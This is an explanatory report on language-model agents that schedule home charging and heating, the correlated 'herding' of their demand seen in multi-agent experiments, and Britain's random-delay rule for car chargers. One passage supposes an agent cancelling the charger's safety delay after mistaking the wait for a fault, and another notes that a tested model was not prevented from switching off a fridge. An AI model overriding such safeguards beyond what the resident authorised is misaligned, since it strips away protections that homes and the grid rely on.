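Most home energy products whose controls companies have described do not clearly let a language model set the schedule. SigenAgent, from the Chinese battery maker Sigenergy, comes closest to the agents in the studies. In *活力中国调研行丨一句“帮我省电费”，AI自动管控全屋光储充*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 王 and 金 (2026) describe how a resident states a goal, such as saving money, using more green electricity or keeping backup power, and the software then makes a plan and coordinates the solar panels, battery and charger. Homes with different goals could get quite different schedules, and the software also spends one to two weeks learning each household's habits.

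According to TaiyangNews' *Sigenergy Launches AI Agent For Solar & Storage*, Sigenergy chief executive Tony Xu said that the company's own agent, not large language models, governs critical operations. This leaves open whether a language model helps choose the daily charging hours.

Sigenergy's descriptions of the resident's role also differ. Sigenergy (2026) says the household planning function acts "only after the user confirms", but in another release it says the software automatically manages when a battery stores, uses or exports energy. In a sponsored article in *Global debut*, Willis (2026) likewise presents autonomous operation as the main advance. The accounts are compatible if a resident approves a strategy once and the software then carries it out every day.

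The company offered SigenAgent as a software update from June 2026 and says its technology runs in more than 200,000 solar and storage systems worldwide. It reports average bills fell by about 70% at around 2,500 sites in Sweden. The company's figures do not show whether the batteries charged at the same time.

The American company Lunar Energy sells home batteries with software that controls when the home stores, uses or exports electricity. In Heatmap's *Running a Smart Home Energy System Takes a Lot of Software* (2026), chief executive Kunal Girotra attributes savings to machine-learning algorithms that monitor the home around the clock. Lunar Energy's *Announcing the next-generation Lunar System and Fast Charger* (2026) lists household demand, electricity rates and weather among the software's inputs. Neither account mentions a language model.

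Lunar also plans to sell a car charger of up to 25 kW from mid-2027. If 100 neighbours each ran one at full power in the same hour, they would draw 2.5 MW, more than three times the 740 kW in the earlier example. The load on a transformer could therefore depend more on the power of the charger than on the kind of software that controls it.

Jackery's Ark AI EMS, announced in June 2026 for homes with solar panels and batteries, also appears to use conventional forecasting. Davis (2026) reports in *Jackery Wants to Stick AI Between Your Solar Panels and Electrical Grid* that the system plans 24 hours ahead based on expected sunshine and learned household habits, and gives priority to the resident's manual commands.

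Google uses generative AI for a different task, writing automation rules. According to Google's support site, a resident can type a description of an automation, and the Google Home app generates a version that the resident can adjust. The app writes the rule once. If the rule starts an appliance when a period of cheap electricity begins, it works like a timer, and many residents could ask for the same rule.

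Home Assistant can give a language model more direct control over appliances. The tools that Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used are openly available, and a resident can connect them to real devices and let the model switch those devices on and off. Some of the models they tested can run on a home computer, without an internet connection or an energy company's involvement. In their tests, nothing prevented one model from switching off the fridge.

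## Groups of language-model agents that respond to the same signal

In the tests of home scheduling, each language-model agent managed a single home, with no neighbouring homes. Other experiments in 2026 gave groups of agents, sometimes dozens, the same choice at the same time. Most used games in which the agents chose between roads, servers or two arbitrary sides. A few concerned energy, and only one of those calculated the voltages on a network.

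### The minority game and the charging hour

In the minority game, an odd number of players each choose one of two sides simultaneously and without communicating, and those on the less crowded side win. The economist W. Brian Arthur described the problem in 1994 using the example of a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too full, and the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned it into a formal game in 1997. No way of choosing can work for everybody, because if all the players use the same reasoning to pick the less crowded side, they end up on the same side and it becomes the more crowded one.

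Choosing a charging hour resembles a minority game when a home's result depends on how many others choose the same hour, as it does on a heavily loaded transformer and, through price feedback, in the wholesale market. But day-ahead prices are fixed before the cars start charging, so the cheapest window is the best choice for every neighbour's agent. The agents face something like a minority game only when they have a reason to avoid the hours others choose, such as an instruction to spread out or a fee that rises with the local load.

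Spreading home electricity use over a night is also easier than the game. A night has many half-hours, and a transformer can supply many homes at once up to its rating, so a home doesn't have to pick a half-hour that only a minority choose. The games are therefore a demanding test of whether agents that can reason about one another will spread out on their own.

### How a slight correlation adds up

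Agents don't have to act in unison to cause trouble. Let each of N agents switch on a device with probability p. The variance of one agent's choice, counted as 1 for on and 0 for off, is p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of these N variances plus a covariance for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents. If every pair has the correlation ρ, each covariance is ρp(1 − p), which gives

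variance of the number switched on = N × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 10,000 agents and a probability of one half, the part before the square brackets is 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500. If the agents are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is √2,500, or 50 devices. If ρ is 0.01, the brackets contain 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101, so the variance rises to about 252,500 and the standard deviation to about 500 devices, ten times as many as with independent agents.

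A correlation of 0.01 can easily arise. For example, the wording of a daily forecast might make every agent switch on with a probability of 0.55 on half of all nights and 0.45 on the others, with the agents choosing independently on any one night. Over many nights, the covariance between two agents' choices would be the variance of that shared probability, 0.05² = 0.0025. Dividing this by the variance of each agent's choice, 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.01. Of 10,000 devices, about 5,500 would run on the higher-probability nights and about 4,500 on the others.

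As a group grows, independent variation shrinks relative to the group's size, but shared variation does not. For a million 7 kW chargers, the standard deviation of total demand is 3.5 megawatts (MW) if they are independent and about 350 MW if the correlation is 0.01. On a street with 36 cars, the same correlation raises the standard deviation only from 3 cars to 3.5. A slight correlation is therefore a concern for the system operator, but a street's transformer is at risk only when the correlation is much stronger.

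The formula leaves out the most predictable kind of herding. If every agent always picks the cheapest hour, p is 1 in that hour and the variance is zero, even though all the devices run at once. A system operator can forecast that peak. Correlation describes the part of herding that changes unpredictably from night to night.

### Strong models that crowd the same side

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) measured the correlation between agents that run the same model, using a minority game with 11 agents. Some used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model, and the others used the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Before each of 100 rounds, an agent saw which side had won the last three rounds and its own results. It then wrote a short rationale and chose a side. Winners scored 1 point and losers scored −1. The researchers analysed the last 50 rounds.

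A single strong agent scored 0.11 points a round more than the weaker ones. With two or three strong agents the advantage was gone, and with six they scored 0.33 points less. Chong and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple balance. For a given history of winners, the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, choosing it about 54% of the time. A strong agent picks one side about 74% of the time, and in their model this is the side the crowd leaves free. That makes the net pull of a strong agent 0.47 (74% minus 26%) and that of a weak one 0.08. If f is the share of strong agents, the two pulls balance when

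0.47 × f = 0.08 × (1 − f)

which gives an f of about 0.14, or one agent in seven. Above that share, the strong agents fill the side they expected to be empty. The measured advantage vanished at a share of 0.13.

The close match is partly luck, because with so few rounds the prediction could have come out anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25. Each setting had only one to three runs, and the lone strong agent's advantage was smaller than its standard error. The strong model also probably hadn't worked out where the crowd would go, since its choices opposed the crowd's lean only 54% of the time. The reversal doesn't depend on that ability, because six agents out of 11 that share any habit will tend to be the majority.

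When all 11 agents used the strong model, they lost an average of 0.40 points a round. Choosing by coin flip would have lost them about 0.25, and a perfect split of five against six only 0.09. The correlation between strong agents was 0.16 in this group and 0.22 to 0.25 in the mixed groups. For a million 7 kW chargers, a correlation of 0.16 would mean a standard deviation of 200,000 devices, or 1,400 MW, which equals the largest sudden loss for which NESO currently plans. On the street with 36 cars, the standard deviation would be nearly 8 cars instead of 3. A game with 11 players cannot show that real chargers would be this strongly correlated, but 0.16 is far above the 0.01 that already matters nationally.

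Copies of other language models also give similar answers outside repeated games. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a letter of the alphabet or a city. Some participants scored by matching a partner's answer and others by giving a different one. When trying to match, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When trying to differ, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

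The models' written reasoning often included the right strategy of picking something obscure, but two copies that look for an obscure city can settle on the same one. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect on the results.

### Agents that cannot flip a coin

Agents that all run one model could still spread out their demand if each made a truly random choice. A language model can draw its words at random, but that does not mean it can reliably make random choices. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested groups of four agents that could not communicate. Each agent decided whether to take part in an activity, and the group's aim was for one third of its members to do so. Home energy agents would face a similar task if the electrical transformer on their street could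 carry only a third of the street's chargers at once.

The agents' instructions included an irrelevant identifier, a long random code. Two of the models, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, often treated this code as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of its possible range. When each agent had a different code, this worked about as well as independent random choices. When all four agents in a group had the same code, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% for independent choices. The average participation rate hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that rate would have missed the problem.

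Codes that differ between agents can fail too. One common type begins with the time of its creation, so codes created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. When agents used these codes, over 90% of them took part instead of a third, because all the codes fell in the lowest part of the range. Home agents also receive shared or similar inputs. For example, a price list might carry one reference number for all customers, and chargers from one production run might have neighbouring serial numbers.

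Telling the agents to decide independently and at random whether to take part, with a probability of one third, only partly helped. With a shared code, 61% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups were still unanimous. Ezaki and colleagues solved the problem by giving each agent a private random number without explaining its purpose. In all 768 answers, the agents took part exactly when their number was below one third.

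Agents do not always use a private random number so well. In the minority game, Chong and colleagues gave one to every player and said that players could use or ignore it. The strong agents' choices matched a simple rule based on the number in 58% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Their correlation fell at two of the three group sizes, but they did not regain their advantage. The participation task had stated a target of one third, which suggests how to use a number between 0 and 1, whereas the minority game stated no target.

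### Nine jobs and two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment with computer servers that more closely resembles the problem of limited capacity. Each agent had one job to finish before a deadline. Server A could process six jobs a round, and server B could process two.

In a first test, 16 agents running GPT-6 Luna could see how many agents had used each server in the previous round. All 16 chose server A, which processed six jobs. The ten agents whose jobs were rejected all switched to server B, which processed two, and the remaining eight all went back to A. All 12 groups followed this same sequence. Jobs finished sooner without the shared counts, because most rejected agents tried A again.

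In the main test, nine jobs were unfinished with one round left. Server A had just recovered from a failure, and every agent received the same accurate record of the recovery. The group could complete at most eight jobs, by sending seven agents to A and two to B. If each agent independently chose A with the ideal probability of 74%, the group would complete 7.40 jobs on average. With four of the five models, nearly every agent chose A, and the group completed about six jobs. Agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and completed an average of 4.88.

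Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to the instructions of four models without saying what it was for. The nine agents in a group either all had the same number or each had a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
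| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Across all groups, GPT-6.1 Sol chose server A 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 times with different ones. The totals were almost the same, but choices varied more within each group when the numbers differed. In a fleet of chargers, correlation likewise changes how many charge at once without changing the average.

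Herding did no harm when there was enough spare capacity or time. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with a second round before the deadline, every job that could be finished was finished, even when all the agents chose A. Herding would likewise do no harm on a street whose transformer has enough spare capacity at night.

### How a warning can keep a crowd in place

An experiment on route choice suggests that a supplier's attempt to prevent a midnight peak by warning its customers' agents could backfire. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every morning. A journey took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, depending on the share of drivers on the road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. The experimenters also tested two of the messages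 given to the agents on groups of 20 people.

| Message every morning | Average journey, 50 agents | Average journey, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | – |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | 62 minutes |
| The name of yesterday's quieter road | 64 minutes | – |
| The same, with a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 minutes | 62 minutes |

Without a message, each agent knew only its own recent journeys, and nearly all of them changed roads every day. One would expect the same cycle from homes that plan tonight's charging from last night's crowding. Naming the quieter road happened to divide the agents almost evenly. After the warning, about 96% of them stayed on the crowded road because they expected the others to leave it. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent that switched would have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26, but hardly any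 did, and the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of the longest runs.

The result depends on the model. Under the same warning, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the quieter road more, but their average journeys grew by only about 3 and 5 minutes. When GPT-5.4 mini was allowed to reason before choosing, its average journey under the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck on one road even without the warning. All the agents had instructions to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another.

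People stayed balanced across the roads because some habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it. The agents had almost no such lasting differences. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to use the road the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. A household that lets an agent choose could be worse off than a neighbour who chooses without one, if both pay for the congestion they meet.

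Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, the average journey was 65 minutes when 5 agents received the warning and the other 15 received the previous day's times. The two messages led agents to behave in different ways that partly offset each other.

The format of the information agents receive can affect whether they synchronize. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, simulated 17 agents moving around a circle, each with its own natural speed. At each step, an agent read where the others were relative to itself and chose to move forward, move back or stay. Nobody told the agents to synchronize. GPT-5.4 mini agents gathered at one point in every run when they read a six-number summary of the others' positions, but in no run when they read a list of the share of agents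 in each part of the circle. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did the reverse at the stronger of two settings for how far each choice moved an agent.

The summary leaves out detail that the list contains, so layout alone may not explain the difference in group behaviour. But some of GPT-5.4 mini's individual choices also changed when Ezaki and colleagues put the same six numbers into a table. Researchers often use circles like this as a simplified model of synchronization, including in power grids, but these agents had no generators, loads or electricity prices. The practical lesson for developers of home agents is to test a whole group with the exact price display it will receive, because the result can't be predicted from the model or the display alone.

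### Four homes and a shared reserve

Unlike the games above, the experiment in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) involved electricity. Four agents running the same model each managed a home with solar panels and a battery, and each had the task of keeping its own home supplied. Every night the homes were short of 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in total, which the agents could take from a shared reserve of up to 60 kWh. The agents could also use less electricity or put some of their daytime surplus into the reserve.

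The reserve refilled itself according to a formula usually applied to fish stocks:

daily refill = r × S × (1 − S ÷ K)

S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and r is its renewal rate. The refill is largest when the reserve is half full and zero when it is empty. The researchers varied r so that the largest refill was more than, equal to or less than the 11 kWh the homes lacked.

The experiment covered three models in 180 runs of 24 days each. As long as the largest refill covered the shortage, the reserve stayed near or above half full. In the scarcest of the main settings, the largest refill was 9.17 kWh, and the reserve ran out in 29 of 30 runs, typically after 14 to 20 days. Most of the resulting shortage came in the second half of the run, when the agents had to buy electricity from the grid.

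This was avoidable, since the gap of 1.83 kWh a day comes to less than half a kilowatt-hour per home, about 5% of each home's night-time demand. The researchers calculated that selfish agents would also have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later days. More reasoning helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite considerably, but not GPT-5.4 mini or Grok 4.3.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the reserve a controlled analogue. It has no wires, voltages or charging limits, and unlike a real community battery, it refills faster when it is half full. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken. They overused the reserve over several weeks rather than all starting at once, so the result provides little evidence about grid frequency. It shows that agents which serve their own homes competently can use up a shared margin that a small saving by each would have protected.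 A transformer's spare capacity is also a shared margin, but it returns every day even if the homes overused it the day before.

### Requests to use less power

A utility could send language-model agents a request instead of a price. *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids* (De Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulated 30 households that repeatedly decided whether to reduce their demand. Everyone gains if most households reduce demand, but each is better off leaving it to the others. Every five rounds, a language model acting as the grid's coordinator wrote a message to six of the households.

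In the last ten rounds, 33.3% of households reduced their demand when the model chose a target group and a theme before writing the message, compared with 27.0% with freely written messages and 28.0% with no messages. The gain over no messages amounts to fewer than two of the 30 households. Each percentage is based on only 300 household decisions, so the difference could be due to chance.

The design of de Curtò and de Zarzà's simulation is more informative about herding than its result. They report that when language models make the decision themselves, they agree to cooperate almost uniformly, whatever the state of the grid. To get realistic variety, the researchers used a formula based on past results and neighbours' behaviour, and let the model shift the probability of cooperating by at most 30 percentage points. Agents that nearly always comply would be valuable in an emergency. But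 if thousands of them cut demand in the same minute and later restored it in the same minute, they would cause the sudden steps and recovery surges already seen with thermostats.

In a follow-up, *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulated 40 electricity users on a single supply line and calculated the voltages. This is the only experiment here that includes an electricity network. Without control, the load at 17:00 reached 1.64 MW, above the limit of 1.1 MW, and the lowest voltage fell to 93.4% of normal, below the minimum of 95%.

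The language model, Llama-3.3-70B, chose among four ways of planning the response and wrote the messages. When free to choose, it picked the same method in all five runs, although a different one gave the best result each time. Ordinary code calculated the schedules and decided whether each household complied, with limited influence from the model. The experiment therefore tests one model as a coordinator rather than several agents that each control a home. None of these studies combines many language-model agents, each choosing its own charging hours, with a calculation of the load on a real or simulated network.

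### A scenario of home trading agents

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a hypothetical scenario in which household agents trade on an open electricity market. An optimistic forecast for renewable power leads several trading programs to buy, which raises the price slightly. Other programs respond to the rising price by buying too. Industry news about the trend attracts more buyers, until a power station failure or a wave of selling makes the price collapse.

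Here a higher price increases demand, unlike in Hirth's simulations. This makes sense only for an agent that expects to resell at a profit. A home with a large battery could trade this way, but a household that only needs a full car by morning has no reason to buy more as the price rises.

Darius and colleagues support the mechanism with evidence from financial and oil markets, where trades don't have to be delivered through a local transformer. They don't expect mature trading agents to follow price signals blindly forever, but they argue that even a short phase of imitation could do damage. They don't estimate how likely or how large that damage would be.

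### How agents might spread themselves out

Language models can read a request, which timers and optimizers cannot. A network operator could ask homes to avoid the half-hour after midnight, and an agent could act on this without new software. The server experiment shows that the request has to be exact. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents with a random number below 0.22 to use server B and all the others to use A, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the rule every time, and the groups completed 7.46 of 8 possible jobs. When the rule covered only the agents with low numbers, Haiku still did well, but GPT-6 Luna completed fewer jobs than without the rule, because many of the agents left to decide for themselves also chose B.

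The rule works because each agent has its own number, which a home agent can get from an ordinary random-number tool. That conventional program then spreads out demand, as a delay built into the charger would, while the language model determines when the request applies and whether the resident can wait.

Agents could also negotiate. In *Conversational Demand Response*, El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and colleagues (2026) linked an aggregator's language-model agent to one that managed a home. The aggregator's agent asked for 3 kW between 17:00 and 19:00. The home's agent used an optimizer to check whether the battery could deliver this, explained the cost and the payment to the resident, and committed only after the resident agreed. The home's agent could also message the aggregator's agent first, for instance to announce a holiday. Exchanges took less than 12 seconds.

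In principle, an aggregator could use such conversations to give neighbours different hours and learn which of them have to leave early. The demonstration didn't test this because it involved only one household. That home also showed the usual rebound, drawing more power from the grid after the two hours ended. If an aggregator made the same request to every home, even well-reasoned replies wouldn't prevent the rebounds from happening at the same time.

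Using different models should also help. Suppose ten unrelated models each control 100,000 of a million chargers, with a correlation of 0.16 between chargers that share a model and none between the others. The standard deviation then falls from 1,400 MW to about 440 MW. In the guessing game, Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models agreed less often than copies of one model. Giving the models different personal descriptions, raising the randomness of their output, or having them write a long list and pick from it also lowered agreement.

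But even pairs of models from different companies were worse than people at giving different answers. In the participation task, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice for 91% to 95% of test codes, whereas independent choices would have matched 53% of the time. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mixed models, so it is still unknown how much mixing them would reduce the correlation.

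Using different models does the least to prevent synchronized demand when agents respond to a published list of prices, as most home agents do today. The cheapest hours are the same whichever model a home uses, so good models will tend to choose them.

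## Britain's random delay for car chargers

A random delay can keep car chargers from starting in the same second, even when every home's software picks the same cheap half-hour. Regulation 11 of the UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* requires private car charge points sold in Great Britain since 30 June 2022 to have one.

### What regulation 11 requires

A charger must wait a random number of seconds before it starts charging a car or changes the charging power. By default, the delay is up to 600 seconds (ten minutes). The charger must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds (half an hour), and the maximum must be adjustable over a network connection.

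If the cheap period starts at 00:30, one charger might pick a random delay of 43 seconds and start at 00:30:43, while the one next door picks 512 seconds and starts at 00:38:32. Both pick new delays the next night. The rule also applies when a charger switches off, since that lowers its power. A million chargers stopping together would remove far more demand than NESO can secure the grid against losing.

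The delay does not operate if the owner or another user has overridden it, if something else, such as a smart meter, has already applied an equivalent one, or while the charger is providing a "response" service. In July 2021 the UK government gave grid balancing that needs a fast reaction as an example of such a service. A charger that waited ten minutes would be too late to help stop a fall in frequency.

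The delay costs drivers little. The average wait is five minutes, in which a 7 kW charger would deliver about 0.6 kWh. If a car needs longer than the whole cheap period to charge, the delay pushes that 0.6 kWh into the expensive hours, which adds about 13p to the bill if the two rates are 7.5p and 30p per kWh.

### How the government arrived at ten minutes

In its consultation *Electric Vehicle Smart Charging* (2019), the government proposed a random delay of up to ten minutes, which only fast grid services could override, because it worried that large numbers of chargers would react to a price signal at once. The idea came from smart meters. Britain's technical standard for them, SMETS2, allows a random offset of up to 30 minutes whenever a price changes or a switch operates, and suppliers must set an offset of up to ten minutes.

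Respondents agreed less about the delay than about some other proposals. Many supported it, especially for when power returns after an outage, but many also worried about inconvenience and asked for an override and a short maximum delay. The government added the override and kept ten minutes as the default. It said it might have to lengthen the default as the number of electric cars grew. That would be much easier than the German solar retrofit because the delay can be changed remotely, while the retrofit usually required a technician to visit each site.

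The impact assessment by the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (2021) cites one measured case of herding. In Electric Nation, a British trial of home charging, drivers who had chosen to delay their charging caused a surge at 22:00 that was higher than the normal peak at the end of the evening rush hour. The substation stayed within its limits, probably because other demand was low by then. The surge shows why simultaneous starts are a concern, but not how long the delay should be. The department gave drivers' convenience as the reason for the ten-minute default and listed grid stability among the benefits it did not monetize.

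Regulation 10 could make such a surge more likely. It defines peak hours on weekdays as 08:00 to 11:00 and 16:00 to 22:00, and requires manufacturers to choose default charging hours outside them. Respondents had warned that a single official off-peak period would create a second peak, so the UK government left the choice open in the hope that manufacturers would choose different hours. But the earliest evening start they can choose is 22:00. If many of them choose it, the random delay spreads the start of charging over only ten minutes.

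### How much the delay slows the ramp

A random delay of up to ten minutes turns the 7 GW step from a million chargers into a ramp of about 700 MW a minute, and a delay of up to half an hour reduces this to about 233 MW a minute. The total rises smoothly even though each charger starts at a random time. With the ten-minute maximum, about 1,670 chargers start every second, and that number typically varies by only about 40.

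The effect on grid frequency is large. During a steady ramp, the power shortfall grows in proportion to time, so the fall in frequency grows with the square of time. If nothing counteracts it,

fall in frequency = ramp per second × time² × nominal frequency ÷ (4 × stored rotational energy)

On a grid with 120 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, a million chargers starting together would pull the frequency down by 0.5 Hz in about a third of a second. With the ten-minute delay, this would take about 20 seconds, and with the half-hour delay about 35. Fast batteries can respond well within that time. The 1,200 MW of battery response in the earlier example would offset the added demand for about five minutes with the half-hour delay, three times as long as with the ten-minute delay.

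It is hard to tell from existing measurements how well the delay works. Half-hourly meter readings, such as those from the Living Lab, are too coarse to isolate its effect. If every car started at a random time in the first ten minutes, the cars would still use 83% as much electricity in the first half-hour as they would without a delay. Bell sees the effect of smart tariffs in British frequency records from years after the rule took effect. However, older chargers without a delay could explain some of that, and even a gradual rise in demand moves the frequency.

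### Why the peak on a street stays the same

The ten-minute delay does almost nothing to reduce the peak load on a local transformer. If the 36 cars on the example street each charge for three hours and start between 00:30 and 00:40, they are all charging from 00:40 until 03:30 and draw 252 kW, the same peak as without the delay.

The peak falls only when the starts are spread over a longer time than one charge takes. The average share of cars charging at the busiest time is then

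charging time ÷ time over which the starts are spread

The table applies this to three-hour charges.

| Starts spread over | Ramp from a million chargers | Highest average load from the street's 36 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 700 MW a minute | 252 kW |
| 30 minutes | 233 MW a minute | 252 kW |
| 3 hours | 39 MW a minute | 252 kW |
| 5 hours | 23 MW a minute | 151 kW |
| 6 hours | 19 MW a minute | 126 kW |
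| 12 hours | 10 MW a minute | 63 kW |

A spread of just over five hours would bring the average load down to 150 kW, the transformer's spare capacity at night. But random starts bunch together, so the load would exceed 150 kW about half the time in the busiest period. Keeping the average load two standard deviations below 150 kW would take a spread of about seven hours. The last car would then start at 07:30 and finish at 10:30, after many drivers have left for work.

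Assigned start times work better than random ones. In a six-hour cheap period, half the cars could charge in the first three hours and the other half in the last three, for a load of 126 kW. If the cars instead started at random in the first three hours, so that they all finished in time, all 36 would briefly be charging at once at the halfway point. But whoever assigns the times has to know which cars share a transformer.

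Since most of the cars would not charge on an average night, the delay leaves the street exposed mainly on unusually busy ones.

### Chargers and commands that escape the delay

The slower ramp depends on nearly all chargers having a working delay. If a fifth of the million chargers had none, those 200,000 would still start at once, and their demand would be enough to match the largest sudden loss NESO currently has to cover.

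Some chargers predate the rule. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy cites an estimate of 160,000 private charge points installed by the end of 2019, most of them in homes, and it assumed that none had a random delay. The rule also exempts rapid and public charge points, and cables that cannot communicate with a network. These cables charge a car slowly from an ordinary socket, but they start without any delay.

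Other chargers may have lost their delay after installation. In *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), the government reports that some companies took the right to override the delay as permission to let users switch it off permanently. The government calls this a "global override" and says it never intended to allow it. Overriding the delay once to charge a car immediately does no harm, since other drivers do this at other times, but a permanent override also removes the delay on nights when the car starts charging at the same time as everyone else's.

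Compliance checks rely heavily on the seller, who signs a statement of compliance and keeps a technical file explaining how the charger meets each requirement. According to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), the enforcement authority can inspect premises and fine a company up to £10,000 for each non-compliant charger. It can also accept the company's promise to correct the problem.

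It is less clear whether the random delay applies when the car controls charging. The law behind the Regulations gives the government power over charge points but not over vehicles, and many cars have their own timers or take commands from an app. The wording of regulation 11 seems to cover these starts, because electricity begins to flow through the charge point whichever device gave the command. In practice, the effect depends on whether the charger adds a delay when a car that has been plugged in for hours begins to draw power.

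Remote adjustment is useful for lengthening the delay, but regulation 11 sets no lower limit on the maximum delay. One faulty update from a company that controls a large fleet could reduce that maximum to a few seconds on all its chargers.

The exception for demand response could become the largest gap. Under the government's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, the delay does not apply when a "load controller" directly controls the service. A load controller is anyone other than the user who creates, changes or times a signal that adjusts an appliance's electricity use. The literal wording exempts both an aggregator that responds to an emergency and one that starts 200,000 cars at 00:30 to catch a low price. The government plans to address this through licence conditions for the companies, but it also plans to exempt companies whose control serves only the consumer.

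### Where to put the delay when a language model gives the commands

A language-model agent could add the delay itself, but the experiments with shared codes showed that models can be bad at choosing random times. Even an agent with a random-number tool might not use it. A company could also add the delay on its own server, where it is easy to update, but a single fault there would affect every customer.

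The safest place for the random delay is the charger's firmware, the software built into the device. The firmware acts just before the current flows, so it delays every command in the same way, whether a timer, an app or a language model sent it. An agent cannot skip the delay by mistake, and changing the model or rewording its instructions does not affect it. The charger also has to work without a network connection, so the delay still operates when the company's server is down.

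An agent could still cancel the delay by mistake. Suppose it sends a start command at 00:30 and finds at 00:31 that the car isn't charging. It might treat this as a fault and cancel the delay, if the charger lets software do that and the agent uses the owner's account. Copies of the same agent in thousands of homes could do this in the same minute. Manufacturers could prevent this by letting only the resident cancel the delay, with a button or a confirmation on the phone, and by having the charger report that it is waiting and when it will start.

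The agent's developer might have a reason to cancel the delay. Where prices change every 15 minutes, as in the Austrian test, a 10-minute delay can push most of a short job out of the cheapest slot, and a 30-minute delay can push all of it out. The loss is small for a three-hour charge.

Adding a second random delay in the agent's software does not reduce the steepest ramp in demand. If the agent and the charger each wait up to ten minutes, the starts spread over 20 minutes but bunch in the middle, where demand briefly rises as fast as with one delay. A single random delay of up to 20 minutes would halve the steepest ramp. This is a good reason for the exception in regulation 11 for equivalent delays, provided that the charger can detect that one has been applied.

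Under the draft rules, the delay could depend on who runs the agent. A model on the resident's computer is arguably the resident's tool, so the charger would wait. If a company ran the same model on its server and sent the same command, the company could count as a load controller, so the car could start charging at once. Keeping the delay for all price-driven charging, and exempting only services that need a fast response, would remove this difference.

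### Extending the delay to heating and batteries

The draft would replace the 2021 Regulations and apply the same ten-minute default, with the same 30-minute capability, to several kinds of electric heating and to home batteries with smart controls. The heating appliances include most heat pumps, storage heaters and some hot-water cylinders. The draft does not cover air-to-air heat pumps, washing machines or dishwashers. If a user cancelled the delay, it would return the next time the appliance ran, which would end the global override. The draft would also remove the penalty limit of £10,000 per charger.

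As of December 2025, the government planned for the charger changes to take effect in late 2026 and the heating and battery changes on 31 December 2027. Existing equipment would not have to be replaced, so appliances without a random delay would remain in use for many years.

A random delay can reduce peak load more for some heat pumps than for cars. In the German simulation by Hein and colleagues, 30 heat pumps of 8 kW refilled their heat stores in about 20 minutes. Spreading their starts over half an hour would cut the peak from 240 to 160 kW, because at most about 20 would run at once. A random delay of up to ten minutes would leave the peak at 240 kW. Neither delay would reduce the peak much for heat pumps that need hours to warm a house.

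BEAMA (2026), a trade association for manufacturers of electrical equipment, opposes the delay for home heating. It argues that a delay is impractical for appliances that are always on and could put people at risk in extreme temperatures. The danger from a single ten-minute wait seems small, since a house that loses 1°C an hour cools by less than 0.2°C in that time. The practical objection is stronger, because the draft requires a delay whenever the appliance's power would change, and many heat pumps adjust their power continuously to match the temperature.

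Heat pumps that follow their own thermostats also usually run at different times from one another. In its introduction to the draft, the government says the delay applies where there is a risk of herding, but regulation 15 contains no such condition. BEAMA asks for that condition to be added for car chargers. Limiting the delay to price changes, shared schedules and power returning after an outage would also address much of BEAMA's objection to the heating rules. Citizens Advice, a British consumer charity, asks for clear explanations of how delays and overrides work, and is concerned about people who need predictable warmth.

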